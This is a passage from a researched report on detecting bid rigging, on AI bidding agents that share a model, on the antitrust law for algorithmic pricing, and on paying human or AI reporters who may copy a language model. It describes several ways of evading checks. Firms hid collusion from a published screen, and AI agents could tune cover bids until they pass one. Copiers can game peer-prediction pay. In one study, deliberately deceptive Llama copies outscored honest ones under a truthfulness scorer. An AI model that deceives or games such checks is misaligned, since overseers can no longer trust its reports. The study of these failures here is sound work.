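- The exchangeability test asks whether rivals' costs affect all bidders in the same way. Suppose firms B and C are equally far from a site. If C moves closer, A should lower its bid by as much as it would if B had moved closer. If A responds to C but ignores B, then A and B may be working together.

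Honest firms can fail the independence test if they share a cost that the analyst can't observe, or an AI model that interprets the tender the same way for each of them. A ring can pass both tests if it inflates all its bids but still varies them with its members' costs.

### A ring that passed

Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino ran a bid-rigging ring from 1999 to 2005. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) uses the ring's written agreement to reconstruct how it worked. Members met every week and shared out contracts, based mainly on each firm's workload and distance from the site. Every firm had to calculate a genuine bid before the meeting. The firms chosen to lose then raised their bids where necessary, but had to be able to justify the figures from the tender documents. Members made no side payments. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply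 of asphalt, which it needed to stay in business.

Because the ring gave contracts to nearby firms, its bids looked competitive. Imhof and colleagues applied Bajari and Ye's tests to 183 rigged tenders. Only 17 of 103 pairs of firms failed the independence test, and 34 failed the exchangeability test. Four pairs failed both, so 56 passed both. (The paper gives 43, apparently because it swaps this figure with the number that failed exactly one test.) After the ring collapsed, 14 of 26 pairs failed the exchangeability test, a larger share than before, though the data from that period covered only 40 tenders.

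The ring raised prices by at least 45%, and even comparing bids with the buyer's own cost estimates didn't reveal it. While the ring operated, bids were close to the engineers' estimates or above them, and afterwards the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below. The engineers had evidently based their estimates on the ring's prices. An analyst who uses past contracts as a benchmark should therefore include some from another region or period.

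Imhof and colleagues say that simple spread screens would probably have caught the ring. Its members kept their bids in a believable order, but the gaps between the bids could still be abnormal.

### Machine learning

A machine-learning screen combines several measures of how the bids are distributed and learns from past cases which combinations point to rigging. In 2019 Martin Huber and David Imhof correctly classified 84% of tenders in markets where every bidder belonged to the ring. Later researchers who included tenders where some bidders were outside the ring classified 61% to 77% correctly.

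These early programs looked at each tender separately. The 2025 study by Imhof and colleagues uses a graph neural network, which also learns from related tenders:

1. It calculates the spread and other statistics for each tender.
2. It links tenders that have many bidders in common, and gives more weight to those close together in time.
3. It combines each tender's statistics with those of the tenders linked to it.
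4. It classifies the tender as rigged or competitive.

The researchers trained the network on all but one market and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each market. Average accuracy was 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, compared with 76% for a program that used only each tender's own statistics. With Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the network's average fell to 84%. It scored 73% in Finland, 71% in Sweden and 69% in Brazil. In Brazil, 68 of the 100 tenders were competitive, so a program that labelled every tender competitive would have scored 68%, almost the same as the network.

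The 91% is probably optimistic. Average accuracy ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the training settings, and the researchers reported the best result on the test markets. An authority screening a new market wouldn't know which settings would work best there.

A more basic problem is the shortage of proven cartels to train on. In Okinawa, the competition authority established collusion in only one of the four markets. The researchers labelled earlier tenders in the other three as rigged because previous work suggested that rigging was widespread there. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. Undetected rings are either missing from the training data or labelled as honest.

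One of the Swiss markets appears to be Ticino, because its numbers of firms and of tenders with at least three bids match Ticino's. There the simpler program, trained on the other seven markets, caught 158 of the 172 rigged tenders, which supports the view that spread screens would have exposed the ring. The program also wrongly flagged 13 of the 38 competitive tenders, a high rate.

False alarms matter more when rigging is rare. Suppose a screen correctly classifies 84% of rigged tenders and 84% of honest ones, and 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged. It flags 42 rigged tenders and 152 honest ones, so only 22% of its flags are correct. That is accurate enough for deciding where to look first, but not for excluding a bidder. False alarm rates also vary widely between markets. The network flagged 32% of competitive tenders in Finland, but only 1% to 6% of tenders in California, where nobody has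 found a cartel.

### When firms learn how the screen works

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested what happens when suspected firms learn about a screen. They picked 240 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked rigged in tenders that the ministry judged on both quality and price. Without rigging, firms that narrowly lost on the combined score should have bid about the same price as the winners, on average. The suspected firms that narrowly lost had bid noticeably higher prices.

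In February 2019 the researchers wrote to 106 of the firms. The letter explained the test and compared a chart of each firm's own bids with that of a company the authorities had caught. The firms that received the letter then began to pass the test, while the others kept failing it.

However, winning bids usually fall when a ring breaks up, and these didn't. More of the losing bids were above the secret reserve price, so they couldn't win. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality mark or none, which would keep them out of the near ties used in the test. Narrow winners also still had less recent work than narrow losers, which is the sign of rotation used in the earlier test. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms went on colluding and hid the evidence. The paper is an unfinished draft and some of these changes are only weakly significant, but together they fit concealment better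 than honest competition.

Publishing a screen is less risky if evading it hurts the ring. For example, a ring could fill the gap above the winning bid with closer cover bids. But the firms making those bids could then win by cutting their price only slightly, giving them more reason to cheat on the ring. Chassang and colleagues cite their own related work showing that screens which every competitive firm can pass always leave a ring worse off, even if it knows about them and adapts. This isn't guaranteed for a screen that honest firms can fail, because ring members could threaten to get a disloyal firm investigated.

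An authority can therefore announce that it screens bids without publishing the exact measures or cut-offs. It should keep secret at least one screen that uses different data, and check whether prices fall when suspicious patterns disappear. Secrecy matters more if the bidders use AI agents. The Ticino builders needed weekly meetings to make their cover bids believable, but software with access to the screen could test cover bids against it and adjust them until they passed.

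## Judging whether bids that move together show collusion

If two firms' bidding agents use the same AI model, their bids can rise and fall together and fail a test of independence without any collusion. An auctioneer that sees this may accuse firms that have never spoken. But if it tests each firm separately, it may find nothing unusual and wrongly conclude that the firms bid independently.

More data makes it more likely that honest bidders who share a model will be mistaken for colluders. Even at the weak residual correlation of 0.053 that *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports for copies of one model, an honest pair's chance of failing a standard test of independence rises from 12% over 200 lots to 80% over 2,800. If the bidders also ask the model what the object is worth, the correlation could be much higher. At a correlation of 0.5, an honest pair would fail 80% of the time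 after 30 lots. Their bids would indeed be linked, but that wouldn't show that the firms had agreed on anything.

### What a test of one bidder can't detect

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each submit bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, both are below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the winning bid averages 2/3. If the bids are always identical, the winning bid averages 1/2. The seller earns a quarter less when the bids are identical, even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

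A test that uses only one bidder's record therefore can't tell independent bidders from linked ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders, it also flags 5% of bidders whose bids are identical, however long the record. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* confirmed this in simulations of up to 20,000 auctions in which two of eight bidders were fully linked. A set of six single-bidder tests flagged a linked bidder 2% of the time, while a test that compared the two bidders' records always found the link.

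A test of one bidder's record can detect the effect of a common influence only when that influence lasts from one auction to the next. If a shared model overestimates demand for weeks at a time, each bidder's bids will drift up and down, and the test can detect the drift. But slow changes in the price of steel would cause the same drift.

The result also holds only if each bidder's own bids keep their competitive distribution. If the members of a ring all bid the reserve price, the distribution of each member's bids changes, so a test of one bidder can detect the ring. The seller also loses little when the bids are weakly correlated. If two bids are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the higher one averages 5.6 above the mean when they are independent and 5.5 above it when their correlation is 0.053.

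### When the seller's loss becomes the bidders' gain

Correlated bids can hurt the seller without helping the bidders. Suppose an object is worth 100 to each of two bidders, who bid at random between 0 and 100, and an outsider always bids 90. If the two bid independently, they earn a combined 0.93 per auction on average. If their bids are identical, they beat the outsider about half as often and earn only 0.50. The seller's average revenue also falls, from 90.97 to 90.50.

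The linked bidders gained in every simulation in which the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. In one with two outsiders, the linked pair won 48.7% of auctions instead of 50%, but earned more overall. Some of the gain came from greater efficiency rather than from the seller. When two bidders' bids vary randomly and independently, the bidder who values the item less sometimes wins by chance. This happens less often when their bids vary together.

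Firms that gain from correlated bids aren't necessarily holding back on purpose. In the paper's two-bidder model, each bidder offers half its value plus a random amount that both share. A bidder who could see the shared amount would earn more by adding only half of it. If both kept adjusting this way, the shared amount would disappear from their bids. So the correlation lasts only while the firms don't notice it or don't adjust their agents.

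Some auditors look for this kind of missed profit by checking whether a bidder could have earned more if it had systematically changed its bids. This test doesn't separate the cases either, because honest bidders whose bids vary randomly also miss profits, and in the simulations linked bidders missed no more than they did. The paper doesn't prove this in general.

### Why more data didn't help on Ethereum

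*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* examines how linked the bids are in a real auction on Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in blocks. Firms called builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have theirs added next. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders.

An investigator who screens pairs of bidders has to allow for chance correlation, which matters less as the data grow. But honest pairs also differ in how closely their bids are really linked, since some share information or suppliers, and more data makes the estimates of those links more precise without weakening the links themselves. To flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, the investigator has to set the threshold above the correlations of at least 95% of them.

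The researchers checked this on 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions. They calculated the correlation that only 5% of pairs exceeded, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the bids to remove any real link:

| Auctions used | Real bids | Shuffled bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

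Many of the closest links were between builders with the same owner, which is legal. Removing the pairs known to share an owner lowered the threshold to 0.81, and removing those that submitted bids at nearly the same moment lowered it to 0.50. According to the paper, these figures are 20 to 32 times the threshold expected from chance alone, but that calculation assumes 20,000 shared auctions and the data contain only 5,408. They are about 6 to 9 times the threshold in the shuffled data.

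The threshold for truly independent bidders could be even lower. The researchers knew the owners of only 9 of the 39 builders in the 24-day data, so some of the remaining pairs may also have had a common owner. But builders that submit at the same moment may be real competitors, in which case 0.50 is too low.

A high threshold can let losses go undetected. The researchers estimate that five builders whose bids had a correlation of 0.50 would cost sellers 4.6% of their revenue without standing out. Two builders would cost them about 0.5%.

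### Counting independent operators

A single operator owned both builders in each of five pairs whose bidding looked like collusion. The two builders bid almost in step, with correlations of up to 0.992, and took the lead from each other only 3% to 6% of the time. The paper therefore proposes that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell legal links from illegal ones.

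Counting bidders by operator instead of by name can make an auction look much more concentrated. On one day, 40 builder names had a concentration index of 0.0655, about what 15 equal-sized bidders would produce. Grouping the names by known operator left 23 bidders and raised the index to 0.2277, about what four or five equal-sized bidders would produce. The index is based on how often each bidder held the highest bid, not how often it won.

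Correlation can help find common operators that nobody has disclosed. A threshold of 0.80 identified 23 of the 24 pairs of builders known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other pairs. But those 24 pairs came from only six operators, so the method could do much worse elsewhere. Grouping builders by behavior alone gave results that varied widely with the settings, and one setting merged two large separate operators and split a third operator's names across groups.

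The ownership results cover a single day, and the researchers could identify a builder's owner only if that builder had won at least once. The builders also don't run language models. The evidence that copies of a model bid alike comes from the laboratory, and the evidence of strong links in a real market comes from Ethereum. Neither shows that shared models are reducing prices in a real auction.

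A procurement office has an easier task than an outsider studying a blockchain, because it can require bidders to name their owners and bidding services. It should count the parties that control the bids, not the models they use. Builders with the same operator typically had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.053 between copies of the same model. Treating every customer of a popular model as one bidder would greatly understate competition.

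### What US law requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts interpret this as requiring an agreement. Under the per se rule, an agreement between competitors to fix prices or rig bids is illegal whatever its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

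Direct proof of an agreement is rare, so a plaintiff can rely on parallel conduct, such as several firms raising prices together, if there is also other evidence of a conspiracy, known as "plus factors". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a competing firm, and traditional signs of conspiracy, such as firms assuring one another that they will act together. In a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that each firm expects its rivals to match a price cut.

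When bidders use the same model, a high residual correlation between their bids is at most evidence of parallel conduct. The shared model may explain the correlation without any agreement, so an investigator needs further evidence to show collusion.

Jo and colleagues suggest two possible plus factors: choosing a less accurate model to match a rival's predictions, and announcing the choice as an invitation to collude. The announcement would be the stronger evidence, because a firm might choose a less accurate model that is cheaper or keeps data private. In their theory, a firm can also profit from matching a rival's model without any agreement, so the choice need not go against its interests.

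### Rivals that use the same vendor

Lawyers compare some conspiracies to a wheel. A vendor is the hub, the competing firms that buy from it are the spokes, and an agreement among those firms is the rim. Without that agreement, the firms only have separate contracts with the same vendor.

Two federal appeals courts have considered hotels that used room-pricing software from one vendor, Cendyn. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) rejected a claim against hotels in Las Vegas. The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and argued instead that the separate software licences together raised prices. Bea compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels hire. Each hotel learns the same thing about its customers, but still wants to win them from the others. This reasoning applied even if a hotel decided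 to buy the software knowing that its rivals used it.

The ruling left several questions open. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Bea noted that such sharing might change the result. Hotels that agreed to follow the software's advice could still be liable, even if each was free to reject it. The court also didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside party binding control over its prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

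In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Here the plaintiffs did allege an agreement among the hotels, saying that each one sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, knew that its rivals did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of these recommendations and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them.

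The plaintiffs also alleged that the hotels acted against their own interests. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The court replied that the alleged conspiracy lay in how they later used the software, not in when they bought it.

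The court assumed that these allegations were true, as it must at that stage, and the plaintiffs still have to prove them. It also accepted a warning that firms shouldn't face liability just for using the same spreadsheet formulas. The two rulings differ in tone, but the courts were judging different claims. For same-model bidders, they suggest the following:

| Arrangement | Likely position under US federal law |
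|---|---|
| Each firm rents the model separately and gives it only public data and its own | No agreement, as in *Gibson* |
| Each firm knows that a service uses rivals' confidential data to recommend bids, and follows its advice | Possible agreement, as in *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
| The firms agree with one another to follow one model's bids | Illegal bid rigging |
| Each firm separately gives the same service binding control of its bids | Undecided in *Gibson* |

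Applying the hotel cases to auctions is an inference, since neither case involved bids.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government accused it of using landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents, and settled with the company in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

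Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage may still recommend rents, but it can train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists other terms. The models can't estimate the effects of location more narrowly than by state. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor.

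Landlords have faced claims too. One, LivCor, agreed to pay $7 million to settle with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Settlements don't show how a court would have ruled, but an auctioneer could borrow some of their terms. For example, it could bar a bidding service from using one client's costs or unsubmitted bids when advising another.

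### California and Europe

Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* notes that new state and local laws are also changing the rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The law defines the term as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms.

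An agent that reads rivals' past bids could fall within that definition even if the bids are public. But two firms that independently choose the same agent would not break the law just by using it. The law makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible and no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

EU law prohibits collusion both by agreement and by "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Firms may still respond independently to what their rivals do. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies could be liable if they knew about the message and did not distance themselves from it. A firm that receives a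 similar message from its bidding service should therefore object in writing.

European officials have confirmed several confidential investigations into pricing software, according to Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe*. In March 2026 the acting head of the EU's antitrust department said a broad review had found "red flags", as Crofts (2026) reported in *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*. The same month, Britain's competition authority opened its first major case about sharing information through algorithms, which involves hotels.

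### A language model as the hub

US enforcers have begun to discuss language models specifically. In *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026), Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, described two competitors that give the same model confidential data on prices or capacity and follow its advice. He said the analysis starts with whether each firm understood that its data would shape the advice its rival received.

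Glad pointed out that most AI providers train their models on what users type unless the user opts out. If rivals know this and enter confidential data anyway, he said, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. An investigator should check the contract before relying on this argument, because terms for business customers often differ from those for the public. A model trained on a firm's data also can't necessarily reproduce that data for a rival.

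Glad, who spoke before the Third Circuit's ruling, said he was not announcing a theory for prosecutions and stressed that these cases depend on whether the competitors agreed. The government may say more in new guidance. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on how competitors may collaborate, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists algorithmic pricing among the topics.

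### Whether same-model bidders can certify independence

Firms that separately chose the same model can truthfully sign the US certificate of independent price determination even if their bids are highly correlated, because the certificate concerns how the firms behaved.

The bidder also certifies that it has not knowingly disclosed its prices to a competitor, "directly or indirectly", before the bids are opened. A firm may be unable to sign the certificate if it gives its planned bid to a shared bidding service, knowing that the service will use it to advise a rival. The person who signs must also be responsible for the price or have authority to certify on behalf of the person who is, so a firm can't leave the responsibility to its agent.

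The certificate gives the auctioneer limited protection, because it doesn't show whether bidders share a model's errors, and firms that have agreed to rig bids can sign it falsely, as the convicted school-milk suppliers did with similar affidavits. The auctioneer could put its questions about models and bidding services in a separate signed declaration, and also ask whether the service advises other bidders and what it does with their data. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would reduce collusion.

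### A working order for an investigator

An investigator can start with pairs of bidders that standard screens have flagged, then work through five steps. The first and fourth are ordinary investigative work. The second and third are proposals that no published investigation appears to have tested, and no one has tested the whole sequence.

1. Identify who controls each bidder, who supplies its agent, and whether one service acts for several bidders. If two bidders have the same owner, count them as one and check whether the auction rules allow both to bid.
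2. Rerun each agent alone on the original tenders (untested). Give it the same model version, settings, instructions and company data as before, but no data from rivals. Because its output is partly random, run it about 100 times per tender and see whether the submitted bid falls within the range that contains 95% of the results. One bid in 20 will fall outside it by chance. If many do, find out whether a person or data from a rival changed them.
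3. Replace one bidder's model with another, keeping everything else the same (untested). Then restore the original model and replace the firm's instructions with neutral ones. This helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions. Different models make some of the same mistakes, so a swap may weaken the link without removing it.
4. Examine the instructions, data and messages. Find out who wrote the instructions, when they changed and why the firm chose the model. Glad notes that automated bids, changes of settings and queries to a language model all leave records. The auctioneer should require bidders to keep these records, since a supplier may delete its logs or retire the model version.
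5. Decide whether the evidence shows an agreement, using the results of the earlier steps.

The main patterns from the reruns would point in different directions:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent working alone doesn't reproduce the submitted bids | A person or outside data changed them | Overrides, messages and data from rivals |
| The link disappears when one bidder changes model | The shared model | Why each firm chose it |
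| The link disappears only when the instructions change | Similar instructions | Whether the firms or a common adviser wrote them |
| The link survives both changes | Similar costs, common data or errors that many models share | Cost records and data sources |

None of these results proves or rules out an agreement. Firms could agree to use the same model because it bids low, and each firm's agent, run alone, would then reproduce that firm's bids exactly. Conversely, a firm's bids may differ from its agent's because an employee overrode the agent for honest reasons. A message in which two firms agree to follow the model's bids would be much stronger evidence than any correlation.

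If the investigator finds such a message, or evidence that firms knowingly relied on one another's confidential data, the auctioneer should preserve the records and refer the case to the competition authority before confronting the bidders. If the shared model explains why the bids moved together and nothing suggests an agreement, the auctioneer should raise the reserve price or bring in more independent bidders at the next sale rather than exclude the firms.

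## Paying for reports when the reporters share a model

A procurement office running an auction may pay engineers to say whether a bidder's design is sound, just as AI developers pay people to label comments as toxic or to pick the better of two answers. Whoever pays for these reports often can't check them, because the truth will emerge only years later or because the question is a matter of opinion. If the fee is flat, a reporter can earn it by pasting the question into a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of crowdsourcing workers did this on text-summarising tasks.

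### Comparing one report with another

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts another reporter's.

Suppose two engineers judge whether designs are sound. Half the designs are sound, and each engineer is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). So if the first engineer says yes, the second will say yes with probability 0.68. The requester uses the first engineer's answer to predict the second's in this way, then pays the first engineer the logarithm of the probability it gave to the second's actual answer, plus a constant to keep payments positive. Leaving out the constant, a truthful engineer expects −0.63, and one who reverses every answer expects −0.90. Telling the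 truth is therefore the best reply to a truthful partner.

The method has two weaknesses. The requester has to know the figure of 0.68 in advance, and the engineers could both say yes to everything, which would earn each of them −0.39, more than they would earn by reporting truthfully.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) dealt with both by giving reporters many similar yes-or-no questions. Their rule pays for agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions. The two engineers agree on the same design 68% of the time. One engineer's answer about one design matches the other's answer about a different design 50% of the time, by chance. Each engineer therefore scores

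$$0.68-0.50=0.18 .$$

Engineers who always say yes agree 100% of the time on both counts, so they score nothing.

Victor Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended this rule to questions with more than two answers. Their correlated agreement mechanism counts two answers as agreeing if reporters give them together on the same question more often than by chance. For instance, if one reviewer is more likely to say "good" when another says "excellent", that pair counts as agreement.

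Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works with a single question. Each reporter gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Reporters earn rewards for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

### What copying earns

Now suppose both engineers paste their questions into the same model, which always gives the same answer to the same question. They agree on every design. If the model says yes half the time, their answers on different designs still match 50% of the time, so each scores

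$$1.00-0.50=0.50 .$$

That is nearly three times what diligent engineers earn, and it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The model could be guessing.

A reporter who copies the model scores poorly if no one else copies it. If the model is right 60% of the time, its answers match a diligent engineer's on 56% of designs, and the copier scores 0.06. But copying becomes more attractive as more reporters do it. In this example, it pays better than diligent work once more than 21% of the other reporters copy, even before counting the effort it saves.

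The rule fails because it assumes that reports are linked only through the thing the reporters are judging. Engineers who copy from the same model also agree with each other, without having studied the design as diligent engineers do. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) states the assumption for a related scheme. Its guarantee covers reporters who each distort only what they have observed, with no shared source of randomness. The paper warns that the guarantee can fail if reporters add useless material that overlaps.

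Bayesian truth serum has the same problem. If reporters expect half the answers to be yes, and copiers push the share to 70%, everyone who says yes earns a bonus until the other reporters learn to expect the higher share.

Using different models only partly solves the problem, because models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have that correlation, two people who each paste answers from a different one score 0.25, still more than 0.18.

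### Paying only for what the model doesn't supply

Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester ask a model the same questions and pay only for agreement beyond what its answers predict. Their rule is a version of correlated agreement:

1. Take a question that both reporters answered, and add a point if they agree on it.
2. Find a different question to which the requester's model gave the same answer as it gave to the first.
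3. Subtract a point if one reporter's answer to the first question agrees with the other reporter's answer to the second.
4. Repeat for many pairs of questions and average the results.

If the model said yes to both questions, two copiers also said yes to both. The points cancel, and the copiers score zero. Diligent engineers still score something, because they notice things that the model misses. If the model is right with probability $a$ and its mistakes are independent of theirs, each scores $0.72\,a(1-a)$. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the scores are:

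| Pair of reporters | Original rule | After allowing for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two diligent engineers | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| One diligent engineer and one copier | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

The diligent score shrinks as the model improves, to 0.06 when the model is right 90% of the time and to zero when it is always right. This makes some sense, since the requester already has the model's answers and needn't buy them again, but it leaves little to reward effort with. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an extreme case, a scheme that couldn't reward honest grading at all because it compared each grader's report with a figure constructed to be independent of what that grader had observed.

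### What the remedy assumes

The remedy uses careful human judgment as the standard, so it suits matters of taste better than questions that models answer more accurately than people. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rule could reward agreement on wrong answers if models are much better than people. The rule also requires questions that are similar enough to pool.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers every way of cheating, but requires that copied answers have almost no link with one another or with the truth after the requester adjusts for its own model's answers. Without this condition, a reporter could sometimes gain by doing the work and then combining their answer with the model's, for example by saying yes if either answer is yes. The second guarantee covers only people who answer some questions diligently and copy or guess the rest. It requires that, after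 the same adjustment, two diligent reports are more strongly linked than two copied reports, or than a diligent report and a copied one.

The researchers checked these conditions on two sets of human labels. In the first, five workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary workers and two experts compared a pair of AI answers to each of 10,461 prompts. The copied answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open-weight models.

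The stricter condition failed, because separate answers from one model stayed linked even after the researchers controlled for another answer from it. The looser condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. It failed only for GPT-4 on the comparisons of AI answers, where the remaining link was 0.256 between two copied reports and 0.225 between two human ones.

Randomness in a model's output can produce such an exception. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of departing from its usual answer each time anyone asks. Two copiers then score 0.115 instead of zero. If the usual answer is right 90% of the time, diligent engineers score 0.106, so copying pays better. In this example, the requester can fix the problem by asking the model three times and using the majority answer, which lowers the copiers' score to 0.035 and the engineers' to 0.077.

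### How well it finds copiers

Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who pasted a model's answers, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real worker outscored a cheat. With GPT-4 as the copied model, the results were:

| Task | Correlated agreement | Same rule, allowing for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% |
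| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% |
| Comparing AI answers | 70% | 85% |

Across five models and four tasks, the new rule came first or tied for first in 15 of 20 comparisons with four older methods. Its lowest average was 78%, while each of the others fell to 68% or lower on at least one task. Its main advantage is therefore that it rarely does badly. It also beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case when the model was asked only half the questions, which lowers the cost of querying the model.

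The rule did well on the comparisons of AI answers even though GPT-4 failed the looser condition there. It probably did well because copiers were at most a fifth of the workers, so they were usually paired with diligent ones. The experiment also treated every original worker as diligent, and nobody was paid based on the scores. The experiment is therefore evidence that the rule can detect copying, but not that it would make people work harder.

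### When the requester doesn't know which model

Allowing for a model does little if it isn't the one the engineers copied. Suppose two engineers copy one model while the requester allows for another, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The copiers' score falls only from 0.50 to 0.44, while diligent engineers now score 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each reporter separately against each model they might be using, then keeping the lowest score. A diligent reporter should do reasonably well on all of the scores, but someone who copies a model's answers does badly on the score for that model. This was the most robust method when simulated copiers chose at random between two models. However, the requester had answers from both models, so the test didn't cover copying from a popular model that the requester had left out. Keeping the lowest of several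 noisy scores also penalises diligent reporters, especially those who have answered few questions.

The problem is less serious if every copier uses a different model, because their answers then tend to stand out from everyone else's, and older methods can detect the copiers.

### Scoring written reviews

Peer prediction originally worked only with simple answers such as ratings. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text by using a language model to calculate the probability of one review's wording given another review. A second version also gives the model a summary of the item under review, so that a reviewer gains little by repeating the summary.

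They tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. GPT-4 first put the reviews into a standard form, and Llama 2 calculated the probabilities. Across 500 comparisons, replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score by 2.9 points, or by 5.4 points when Llama 2 was also given the paper's abstract. But scores varied so much that, if the differences follow a normal distribution, the human review would score higher only about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it.

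The other review in each comparison was human, so the experiment measured how a lone reviewer who copied from a model would score, not how two reviewers who used the same model would score against each other. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are also well behind current models.

Robertson and Koyejo asked a language model whether two reports describe the same source, instead of which is better. When they altered the reports to fool the evaluator, this method still ranked pairs of faithful reports above pairs containing a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time. The figure for models that judged quality directly was 54% to 67%.

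### Evaluating and training models

The reporters can also be AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict other models' answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

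Their proofs cover a participant that deceives alone, but not collusion. They also define honesty as reporting what one believes. Copies of a model that share a mistaken belief could therefore all report it honestly, and each copy's answer would help the expert predict the others'.

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several participants deceive in the same way, by giving four copies of one Llama model either honest or deceptive instructions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, of 360 million parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The deceptive copies had similar instructions and didn't need to agree on anything, so the problem can come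 from similarity as well as from collusion.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on differences between models. Three small models from different developers answer a maths problem in turn, each after seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with a smaller adjustment if that answer already predicted the reference well. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points across three sets of problems. Two Llama models of different sizes also improved when trained together, so the models don't have to come from different developers. But the training never uses the correct answers, so it can't directly correct a mistake that all the models make.

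### Choosing how to pay

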